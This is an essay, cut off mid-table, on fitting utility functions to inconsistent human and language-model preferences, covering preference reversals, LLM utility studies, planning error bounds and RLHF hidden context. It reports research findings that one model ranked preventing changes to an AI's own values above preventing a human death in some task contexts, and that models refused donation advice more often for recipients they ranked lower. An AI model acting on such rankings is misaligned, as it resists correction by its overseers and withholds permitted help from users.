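People's rankings of gambles can change when they name prices instead of choosing. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported such preference reversals in 1971, and the economists David Grether and Charles Plott studied them again in 1979. A typical pair of bets is:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
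| Safe bet | 35/36, to win $4 | 1/36, to lose $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36, to win $16 | 25/36, to lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people choose a safe bet over a long shot, but ask more for the long shot when they have to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Suppose a woman who chose the safe bet asks $3.75 for it and $5 for the long shot. If she values each bet exactly as much as its price, her preferences form a cycle. She likes the long shot as much as $5, prefers $5 to $3.75, likes $3.75 as much as the safe bet, and prefers the safe bet to the long shot.

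Random error alone doesn't explain this, because far fewer people make the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people use different methods for the two tasks. When they set a price, they start from the amount they could win and lower it to allow for the chance of losing, but not by enough. When they choose, the chance of winning matters more to them. Grether and Plott designed their experiments to discredit this work as applied to economics. They paid participants according to their decisions, in case people had been careless because nothing was at stake, but the reversals persisted.

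A function fitted to the woman's prices might predict her prices for other bets very well and still be wrong about most of her choices between a safe bet and a long shot. It would probably do better on pairs where one bet has both the larger prize and the better chance of winning it, because both methods then favour the same bet. (The two types of question that Ford and colleagues put to language models compare valuations in a similar way.)

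### How much of a choice anyone could predict

Even new choices of the same kind can be hard to predict. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) ran what was then the largest experiment on choices between gambles (*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*). They built theories of choice into neural networks so that a computer could search for the version of each theory that best predicted the data. With this method, they recovered earlier discoveries, showed that existing theories could be improved on, and found a more accurate model.

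Their more accurate models let the value of a gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, even when the setting and the type of question stay the same. The new model contains two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, and the pair of gambles determines how much each one counts.

A prediction that is right three times in four may be poor or nearly perfect, depending on how predictable the person is. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, therefore measure the share of the predictable variation that a model captures, which they call completeness:

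completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error).

Suppose that random guessing gets 50 percent of someone's choices wrong, a utility function gets 25 percent wrong, and the best possible prediction gets 20 percent wrong because she sometimes answers the same question differently. The function's completeness, meaning the share of the possible improvement over guessing that it achieves, is (50 − 25)/(50 − 20), or about 83 percent. Researchers can estimate the lowest achievable error by training a machine-learning system on a large dataset.

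Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to three problems: how much money people consider equivalent to a lottery, how they play a game the first time, and how they make up sequences meant to look random. An earlier version, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, reports that existing models varied considerably in completeness. It adds that if completeness is low, a better model could improve predictions using the same information. If completeness is high but predictions are still poor, researchers should look for new information about the situation.

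The foraging animal from the last section shows that high completeness doesn't guarantee accurate predictions in new situations. Over its ten days of varying hunger, an observer who doesn't measure hunger does best by predicting the majority choice in each pair, which is right 22 times out of 30. The ranking "field, den, bush" makes exactly these predictions, so its completeness is 100 percent. But the ranking will fail in a week when the animal is hungrier or less hungry than usual, whereas an observer who measures hunger can predict every choice.

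A model can also have high completeness because it is too flexible. Fudenberg and Liang (2020) point out that if a theory can approximate most patterns of behaviour, its success with the actual data is no evidence that it is relevant. So they also measure a model's restrictiveness, which is how poorly it fits arbitrary behaviour. The utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does would have perfect completeness and no restrictiveness.

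### Utilities of language models

Researchers have run all three tests of transfer on language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (February 2025) fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. Each pair appeared in both orders, and a program selected the pairs whose answers would be most informative.

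Mazeika and colleagues fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome has its own average utility μ and its own amount of noise σ:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)).

This version can fit the customer with a variable taste for soup, so it is more flexible than the single ranking with equal noise that Chawla and colleagues rejected. Mazeika and colleagues checked how often the fitted utilities predicted a model's majority choice in pairs left out of the fitting. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

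Larger models also had fewer cycles. Among three randomly chosen outcomes, the probability of a cycle fell below 1 percent for the largest models, compared with 25 percent for coin tosses. Larger models also answered more decisively. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a sign of complete preferences, but forced choices can't reveal whether a model leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked.

Some tests went beyond new pairs to lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. A lottery's fitted utility was close to the average utility of its prizes, and closer in more capable models. The same held when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of "a Democrat wins the US presidency in 2028" was roughly the average over the possible candidates. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a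 fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. That is far better than chance with so many paintings to choose from, but the models still often named a different option.

The most widely discussed results concern exchange rates between lives. For different numbers N of people saved in one country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

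U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

and compared the curves for different countries. They found that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If asked directly, the same model may deny preferring either population.

Estimating exchange rates requires much more precise utilities than ranking outcomes does. Suppose that a is 0.5 for country X, and that saving one person in country Y has a utility 1.15 higher than saving one person in X. Then N people in X are worth one in Y when 0.5 × ln(N) = 1.15, which makes N about 10. If the gap were 0.8 instead, saving one person in Y would still rank above saving one in X, but N would halve to about 5.

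### The same choices during a different task

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their results held after translation and rewording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task the model was doing when it chose. The model made its choices while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script, or with no task, as in the earlier work. It could write out brief reasoning before answering. The experiments covered five models and over 1.2 million choices, some between countries and others between outcomes from a set of 50, such as gaining money, preventing a death or avoiding a shutdown.

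The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed across contexts. The rank correlation between pairs of contexts averaged 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues compared exchange rates across all five contexts. In each context, they fixed the utility of "no change" at 0 and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another. They then divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest.

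| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Largest ratio ÷ smallest, median pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |
| Average | 61% | 2.47 |

The figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme contexts. Two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Some of the variation is sampling error, since the largest of five noisy estimates would exceed the smallest even if the true ratio never changed. The ratio is least reliable when the outcome in the denominator is worth about the same as no change, because dividing by a number near zero magnifies small errors. This may be why one pair in twenty shifted by a factor of more than 38.

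High overall correlations can hide changes within a group of similar outcomes, as with the rankings of ordinary and luxurious foods. The overall correlation is high partly because curing a disease ranks above a nuclear war in nearly any context. Among outcomes about human life, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged only 0.71, and for Qwen it was 0.42. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values or design above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other contexts. A single function fitted without a task would not capture these differences, which concern the choices that matter most to people who study AI safety.

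Models' choices between countries support the view that the differences are systematic. Trhlik and colleagues asked models questions such as which of two countries had better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Changing the task significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37 percent of comparisons, compared with 10 percent for rewording the question and 5 percent for changing the setting that controls how random the model's answers are. All five models favoured countries of the Global South more than usual when writing a video script, and those of the Global North more than usual when they had no task. Adding the task to the description of the options should therefore improve predictions, and asking without a task doesn't give a neutral baseline.

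An agent's choices can change between contexts without its preferences changing. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it predicts would suit Reddit or the user, much as Sen's guest leaves the largest apple because he is in company. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish this explanation from a change in preferences. Either way, a utility function fitted in one context can mispredict choices in another.

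### From preferences to advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, 2026) tested five models on other kinds of behaviour. They first asked each model which of two donation recipients it preferred, for all 2,556 pairs of 72 recipients, and used the answers to rank the recipients with the Elo system used in chess. In separate conversations, they asked the models for advice about donations, or gave them tasks in which success would supposedly earn money for one of the recipients.

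| Behaviour | Relation to the fitted ranking |
|---|---|
| Ranking 36 recipients directly | correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Recommending one of two recipients | correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to recommend | more refusals for less preferred recipients, correlation of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering questions about a text | more accurate for preferred recipients in two models, less accurate in one, no clear relation in two |
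| Longer tasks with software tools | no relation found |

The ranking predicted behaviour best when the new question was most like the ones used to fit it. For example, recommending a recipient is nearly the same task as saying which one the model prefers. The ranking also predicted refusals, which is more surprising because nobody had asked the models to refuse more often for some recipients than for others.

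A correlation can be high even when the effect is tiny. In one model, the correlation between preference and accuracy was 0.64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The result for longer tasks is less certain, because Slama and colleagues tested only the five most and five least preferred recipients and could easily have missed a small effect.

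Games offer another test, because each choice has a payoff. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers to questions and uses them to predict the last round of several games. In the last round there are no later moves to plan for, so poor planning can't explain a wrong prediction. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself received. Errors about the partner's payoff and the effect on the environment varied by game and model.

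One response is to fit the function to the kind of decision one wants to predict. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its decision and for the probabilities it assigns to the unknown facts. They then estimate how bad the model considers each kind of error by finding the values that best explain its decisions. Suppose a model recommends treatment whenever it thinks the chance of a disease is above 20 percent. At that threshold, it treats an 80 percent chance of an unnecessary treatment as equal to a 20 percent chance of a missed case, so it must count a missed case as four times as bad. Asking for the probabilities helps to separate beliefs from values, which Karla's choice between the picnic and the museum could not do. This method works only if the model decides using the probabilities it reports.

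### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. They used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities for seven models over outcomes that involved saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, or enacting policies. The fitted functions predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. Some of these choices were easy to predict, since every model prefers to save more members of the same group. But accuracy was 92.1 percent for policies, which can't be ranked by counting.

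The models then entered imaginary competitions in which they wrote essays, summarised grant proposals, reported on technical failures or translated from Chinese. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Zhou and Ackerman compared pairs of entries by the same model on the same task, one written for an outcome in the top third of the model's ranking and the other for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised. Zhou and Ackerman used further comparisons to test whether other changes to the prompt affected quality.

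| Comparison | Wins for the entry named first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for maximum effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

These percentages leave out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and less preferred outcomes. The interval excludes a large effect of preference but not a small one. The preferred outcome did not clearly improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the appeal for effort did so in 25. The appeal also made essays 17 words longer on average, compared with 0.3 words for a preferred outcome.

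Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences do not act as incentives, and that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence of desires that would motivate a model elsewhere. On the behavioural reading, the utility function still accurately describes the choices it was fitted to predict. The result is a greater problem for mentalists such as Dietrich and List, who expect preferences to motivate actions. The problem is less serious if something else could have prevented a real preference from affecting the work.

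The appeal for effort improved the models' entries, so they were able to write better. But entries written for preferred outcomes did no better than entries written without that appeal for a fixed good cause, care at a children's hospital (48.6 percent wins). Larger differences in utility did not reliably produce more wins either. Zhou and Ackerman still found no effect when they let the models reason before writing, in case the models needed time to consider the offer.

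It is harder to rule out that the models didn't believe the offer. They did worse work when the sponsor would fund a harmful project, so they did not simply ignore the outcome. But safety training teaches models to react to descriptions of harm, including fictional ones, so a model could write a worse essay after reading about a harmful project without believing that the sponsor exists.

Even a model that believed the offer and wanted the outcome might write equally well for both prizes. Suppose that extra effort raises the chance of winning by p and has a cost c for the model. If an outcome is better than nothing by u, a model that maximises expected utility makes the effort when

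p × u > c.

Suppose p is 0.02 and the two outcomes have utilities of 1 and 3. Extra effort then adds 0.02 to expected utility for one outcome and 0.06 for the other, so the model treats them differently only if the disutility of effort is between these numbers. If effort had no disutility, the model would do its best for both, but then the appeal for effort could hardly have improved entries written for the children's hospital. If the disutility were 0.1, the model would make no extra effort for either. This is consistent with the results, but nobody has measured whether effort has any disutility for a language model, or how much, and an observer who could choose the value freely could explain any result.

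If a model considers an outcome worse than nothing, and its ranking is a motive, it should try to lose, however little effort winning would take. This may apply to a total ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty, which the models ranked near the bottom of the policies. Yet Zhou and Ackerman found no domain, policies included, in which a larger difference in utility significantly increased the preferred side's wins. I think this makes it more likely that the rankings were weak motives at best, at least for writing tasks in these seven models. Zhou and Ackerman tested neither the most advanced models nor people. Someone who would sincerely rather save an elephant than a cockroach might also translate a page equally well for either.

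Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects in their experiments. Training a model to be helpful may make it do good work whatever it prefers, so that a real preference has little effect on the result. Or the ranking may consist of associations learned from text, which determine the model's answer when it is asked for a comparison but otherwise have little influence. They propose comparing models with different amounts of helpfulness training. If that training suppresses the effect of real preferences, a model with less of it should do noticeably better work for the recipients it prefers.

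## Planning with a utility function fitted to inconsistent preferences

A utility function that predicts most of an agent's choices can still be a poor guide for choosing on the agent's behalf. To predict most choices, the function only has to be accurate about the options that usually come up. But a planner (a person or program that uses the function to choose for the agent) looks for the option with the highest score, which may score highest because it is good or because the function overestimates its value.

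### When the highest score is a safe choice

Suppose the agent has its own evaluation v, which gives every option a value, and the fitted function u is never more than e away from v. Let x be the option with the highest fitted score and y the option that is best by the agent's own evaluation. Then

v(y) ≤ u(y) + e ≤ u(x) + e ≤ v(x) + 2e.

The first and last steps hold because u and v differ by at most e, and the middle step holds because x has the highest score. So the agent loses at most 2e by choosing x. The loss can be exactly 2e. For example, if x is worth 4, y is worth 6 and e is 1, both may score 5, and the planner may pick x.

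A small average error gives no such guarantee. Suppose there are 1,000 options. The function is right about 999 of them, which are worth between 0 and 10, but it gives a score of 100 to the other, which is worth −50. The average error is 150/1,000 = 0.15. The function also puts 99.8 percent of all pairs in the right order, so it would predict choices between random pairs extremely well. But the planner picks the option worth −50 because it has the highest score.

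More options make this problem worse because they give the planner more chances to find a large error. Even small random errors have some effect. If 1,000 options are all worth 5 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 8.2 on average. The planner loses nothing by choosing the option with that score, but the score overstates the option's value by about 3.2.

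If large errors are rare, a planner can reduce the danger by not always choosing the option with the highest score. Suppose the 999 ordinary options are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the planner picks at random from the 100 options with the highest scores. It then has a 1% chance of picking the bad option, and the average result is about 8.9.

Errors can also add up when a plan has many steps. Suppose a planner chooses each step to maximize its immediate reward plus γ times the fitted value of the situation it leads to, where γ is the discount for each step of delay. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves that if the fitted values are within e of the true ones, the total loss is at most 2γe/(1 − γ). Each step can add up to 2γe to the loss, discounted by how far in the future it occurs. The limit is 18e when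 γ is 0.9 and 198e when γ is 0.99.

### Agents without a fixed evaluation

The 2e bound assumes that the agent has one fixed evaluation. An inconsistent agent may have a different one in each context, or none if its preferences form a cycle. If it has several, the bound applies to each context separately, with e as the largest gap between the fitted function and that context's evaluation. If two contexts' evaluations of an option differ by d, then e is at least d/2 in at least one of them, whatever function is fitted.

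Planning with a fitted utility function is sometimes good enough. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which the median valuation of a coffee mug was $7.12 among students who had received one and could sell it, and $3.12 among students who could choose between a mug and money. If one person had both valuations, a utility function that set the mug's value at $5.12 would be within $2 of each. If a planner used that function to choose between the mug and some amount of cash for her, she would lose at most $2 by either valuation.

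Other agents' preferences are too inconsistent for this to work. Suppose a program books a woman's Friday evenings, and learns her preferences by asking what she would like to do the following Friday. When she answers in the morning, she ranks a party first, dinner with friends second and the cinema third. When she answers in the evening, she ranks dinner first, the cinema second and the party third.

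| | Party | Dinner | Cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the morning | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Value in the evening | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Midpoint | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The midpoints are up to 5 away from her evaluations, so the bound allows a loss of 10, the whole scale. The program could predict her answers by recording the time of day and using two functions. But the two functions recommend different bookings for the same Friday evening.

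### What one fitted score does with several rankings

Chatbot developers often combine conflicting judgments into one score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons, then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) examine what happens when the comparisons depend on what they call hidden context, which is anything relevant that the fitted model omits, such as who is judging, by which criterion or on what day.

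The fitted scores provably rank the options by Borda count, a term from voting for the average rate at which an option beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of options drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any option any score.

At the best fit, each option's total predicted wins equal its actual wins, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. An option's predicted wins rise with its score, so an option that wins more often must have a higher score.

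Suppose the booking program asks 60 percent of its questions in the morning and does not record the time:

| | Beats party | Beats dinner | Beats cinema | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Dinner | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| Cinema | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

She chooses the party over each alternative 60 percent of the time, but dinner gets the highest score because she always chooses it over the cinema. The fitted model predicts that she will choose the party over dinner only 42 percent of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes the long-known result that Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

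Dinner's lead depends partly on which questions the program happened to ask, and when. The party would have come first if the program had never compared dinner with the cinema, or if it had asked more than two thirds of its questions in the morning.

Booking dinner may still be sensible, since it is never her last choice. If the utility gaps between her first, second and third choices were all equal, Borda count would rank the options by their average utility. But with the values above, the party has a higher average than dinner, 6 against 5.2. Borda count doesn't reflect this because it counts how many options the party beats in the morning, but not by how much.

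Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which this matters more. A company trains an assistant for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income applicants would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave the grants out. But mentioning them would only slightly inconvenience the majority, and would be very valuable to the rest.

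The fitted ranking matches average utility if hidden context only adds independent noise with the same distribution for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without such an assumption, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, even from unlimited data.

### Correcting for a bias

If one of the woman's evaluations is a mistake, the planner should use the other. To find out which is mistaken, the planner needs a model of how her choices depart from what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents such a model for temptation. Its agents discount the future hyperbolically, so their preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer.

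The agents walk around a small town looking for a place to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. The model treats Alice as naive about her future choices and Beth as sophisticated. Since Alice set out for the café, she must value it more than the donuts, but not by too much, or she would have walked past the shop.

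The program considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, strength of discounting and random error, and calculates how probable each is given the route the agent took. In one test, an agent ate donuts on two occasions and went to the café once, by the longer route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model that assumed no time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as random error.

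Evans and colleagues showed the same three routes to 50 people, and 54 percent thought that the agent preferred the café. This is weak support because the margin of error was 7 points, so an even split is within it. When people had already seen the agent choose the café twice and knew that it was well informed, they favoured temptation as the explanation for Alice's route. Without this information, they more often thought that she had not known about a closer donut shop, or that she preferred the one she chose.

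Economists have proposed similar corrections for real decisions. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but the answers were inconsistent. In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker suggested fitting prospect theory to the answers. This theory has one part for how people distort probabilities and another for how much more they mind losses than they enjoy gains. The doctor then removes both parts from the fitted model and chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility.

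Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies that all such corrections depend on assumptions that the planner cannot confirm from the choices. Evans and colleagues treat Alice's undiscounted utility as what she really prefers, but someone else could hold that she discovers what she wants only when she smells the donuts. The correct model may also change while the planner is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who make poor choices at first and improve with experience. It proves that a planner can infer such a person's goals in some settings, but that no guarantee is possible in others.

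### Preferences that no context contradicts

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) say that a person *unambiguously chooses* x over y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the context. A planner should act on these unambiguous choices and leave other comparisons open, so it doesn't have to decide which context reveals her true preferences. In the example, the woman never chooses the cinema when she could have dinner, so the program should not book the cinema if dinner is possible. It may book either the party or dinner, because she sometimes chooses each over the other.

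This relation never forms a cycle. Suppose A were unambiguously chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. When all three are available, the agent must choose one of them. Whichever it chooses, an option unambiguously chosen over that one is also available, which contradicts the claim that the agent never makes such a choice.

The traveller prefers Rome to the mountains, the mountains to home, and home to Rome. Suppose he picks Rome when all three are available. He then unambiguously chooses Rome over the mountains and the mountains over home. He doesn't unambiguously choose either of home and Rome over the other, because he picks home when those are the only two options but Rome when the mountains are also available. The relation is therefore not transitive, but it has no cycles, so a planner can still use it.

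Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other relation can rule out more options without overruling some choice the person makes. If her inconsistencies are minor, the planner can ignore them and still have approximately the right criterion. In this precise sense, one utility function can be good enough for planning even though it is not exact.

Bernheim and Rangel explain why it does not help a planner to remove the woman's conflict by treating "the party, chosen in the morning" and "the party, chosen in the evening" as different options. Once the program makes the decision, the option becomes "the party, chosen by the program", and her own choices give no information about that. They therefore separate what affects the experience from what affects only the choice. The description of a meal should include how hungry someone will be when she eats it, but not the time at which she orders it.

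The method's main weakness is that a single contrary context can cancel a preference. If someone preferred dinner to the party in 999 contexts out of 1,000, the planner would still have to treat the comparison as unresolved. Bernheim and Rangel allow planners to disregard some choices, such as those a person made while confused or manipulated, but they want an explicit justification. When a person's choices change over time, they think the choices alone cannot show which one the planner should follow. Some people trust the earlier choice because temptation was further away, while others trust the later one because the person could appreciate the reward properly.

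### Keeping several functions

A planner can also keep a separate utility function for each context and decide how to combine them. If any set of options can occur in any context, one option is unambiguously better than another under Bernheim and Rangel's relation exactly when every function ranks it higher. A planner who wants a single answer could instead choose the option with the highest average utility across the functions, or the one whose lowest utility is highest.

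| Method | Booking for Friday |
|---|---|
| One fitted score | dinner |
| Average utility, with 60% weight on the morning | party |
| Best worst case | dinner |
| Correction for a bias in the evening | party |
| Correction for a bias in the morning | dinner |
| Preferences that no context contradicts | party or dinner |

All of these methods reject the cinema and differ only in whether they choose the party or dinner. Using the average or the worst case requires comparing utilities between contexts, for instance by assuming that a 10 in the morning is worth as much as a 10 in the evening. Her choices within each context do not establish how the two scales compare. The weight of 60 percent is also hard to justify, because it only reflects when the program asked its questions.

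Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a related method that gives each option a distribution of scores rather than a single score. The distribution is wide when the contexts disagree about the option. They used a public dataset in which people had compared chatbot answers, half the time by helpfulness and half the time by harmlessness. The fitted models did not take the criterion as an input. Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested the models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The cautious version in the table judges each answer by the bottom 1 percent of its distribution.

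| Method | Comparisons used | Harmful answer scored above safe one | Accuracy about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

On its own, replacing the single score with a distribution raised the error rate on jailbreaks. Using the distribution to be cautious lowered the error rate and reduced accuracy about helpfulness by only two points. A second version of the method, which used normal distributions, lowered the error rate less, to 20.3 percent.

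A planner can also use the distributions to look for signs of hidden context. In the version with normal distributions, the content of the answers accounted for 89 percent of the variation in utility when all comparisons were about helpfulness and 77 percent when all were about harmlessness, but only 53 percent when the two were mixed. A planner who sees such a drop has reason to look for the missing context before acting on any single score.

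### Whether there is a consistent agent to recover

Correcting for a bias makes sense only if people have underlying preferences for the bias to distort. Infante and colleagues criticise what they call preference purification, in which economists try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell whose flaws stop the agent from getting what it wants. Psychologists have explained many of the supposed flaws, but nobody has explained how the inner agent arrives at consistent preferences.

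Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive one has probably misunderstood the prices, because everyone would rather pay less. But often there is no such standard. In a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. The time of choosing seems irrelevant, but we can't conclude from this whether an apple or a chocolate bar is the correct choice.

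Infante and colleagues illustrate the objection with Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with an imaginary SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice should reveal what Joe really prefers. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much Joe would enjoy the cake, but this may not determine which is better overall. If it doesn't, SuperReasoner makes no error by taking whichever is more prominent, as Joe does.

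If a rational agent must always have a preference, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and Joe can hardly have wanted it all along. Infante and colleagues compare this with Leonard Savage's reaction to Allais's gambles. Savage at first made the same choices as most people, which violated his own theory. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets and concluded that 89 of the tickets should make no difference, though he still felt drawn to his original choices. It is hard to say whether he discovered his real preference or replaced it.

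*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purified preferences only have to be structurally rational, a planner can look for a consistent set of preferences without supposing that an inner agent has reasoned its way to them. This answers the psychological objection, but more than one consistent set may still be suitable. For example, "always the cake" and "always the fruit" are both consistent, and Joe's choices are equally far from each.

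Hausman, whose account of preferences is one of the critique's targets, also replied. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in *On the Econ within* (2016) that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. Thoma (2020) calls their critique powerful while discussing how economists can measure the welfare of people who lack a single integrated preference relation.

The objection is strongest against corrections such as the doctor's, which assume that the patient has consistent preferences behind her answers. Bernheim and Rangel's relation does not assume this, because it uses only what people choose, but the objection applies again once a planner disregards some choices as mistaken. Some planners can instead ask the person. The booking program, for example, could tell the woman that her answers change between morning and evening, and let her decide which to follow. Her decision would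 be useful even if she formed the preference only when asked.

### Planning for oneself

People can also score their own options. Someone looking for a flat might give each of five flats a score from 0 to 10. If she trusts every score to within one point, she can use the 2e bound to decide when to stop comparing. A flat that leads by more than two points must be the best of the five. If the lead is smaller, she can find out more about the flats with the closest scores, or take the top-scoring flat and accept that it may be up to two points worse than the best one. Her scores are a partial utility function, which covers the five flats and does not commit her to any view about jobs, holidays or ethics.

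The online post *Against utility functions* objects to a more ambitious use, in which people reason about ethics as if they knew their whole utility function. It describes the idea as an occasionally useful metaphor at best, and at worst a source of bizarre conclusions about what people ought to do, which some may act on. It also argues that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem seems stronger than it is, because applying it to a life would require someone to know probabilities and utilities precisely, calculate them in time to act, and decide at the start how to behave in every later situation.

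A commenter replied that the theorem assumes none of this, and that the difficulties arise only when someone tries to calculate with an explicit function. Another pointed out that a single plan can include instructions for every piece of news that might arrive. This is mathematically sound but, as the second commenter accepted, rarely practical. A plan for ten decisions in a row, with either good or bad news between consecutive decisions, needs instructions for 1,023 situations.

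Other commenters worried about extreme cases. Suppose a stranger asks for five dollars and promises an enormous reward in return. If the reward would be worth 10¹⁵ dollars to you, and you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is honest, his offer has an expected value of $1,000. Nearly everyone would refuse, including people who recommend maximising expected utility. The offer resembles the one option in a thousand with a score of 100. The estimate may be reasonable for ordinary decisions, but a maximiser will choose the one offer that the estimate gets absurdly wrong.

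One commenter argued that a method that gives good results in 99 decisions out of 100 is worth keeping, as long as its users learn where it fails, but another held that even one bad result reveals a flaw that users should correct. These positions are compatible if the correction is a rule about when to use the estimates. For example, someone could rely on her scores for flats like those she has lived in, but distrust her scores for flats far outside her experience.

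Some people hope that a utility function will at least stop them from switching back and forth between options. One example in the comments is a man who wants a relationship when he is single and wants to be single when he is in a relationship. A single ranking would stop him from switching, but he might be unhappy with either result. One commenter suggested that he always wants both intimacy and freedom, and notices whichever he lacks. In that case, he would do better to look for a relationship that leaves him more freedom than to rank his two current options.

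According to the post, consistency may also not always be an improvement. If someone is wrong about what she values, acting consistently on the mistake can be worse than acting inconsistently, so inconsistency can be a hedge against very bad decisions. For example, a man who decides that only his savings matter may turn down every invitation for a year, when he would have accepted some if he had kept deciding case by case. A list of scores for five flats carries less of this risk, because a mistake can affect only where he lives.

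## Whether inconsistent agents become easier to describe with one utility function

The usual argument for expecting agents to become more consistent is the money pump. Inconsistent preferences can cost an agent money, and agents tend to stop doing what costs them money. If this pressure is strong enough, agents that trade, compete or reflect on their choices should become more consistent over time, and a single utility function should describe them more accurately.

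### Losing a cent at a time

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses pizza to explain the money pump. Suppose a woman prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She has a slice of mushroom pizza and $10 when a trader makes her three offers.

| Offer | Slice she then holds | Money left |
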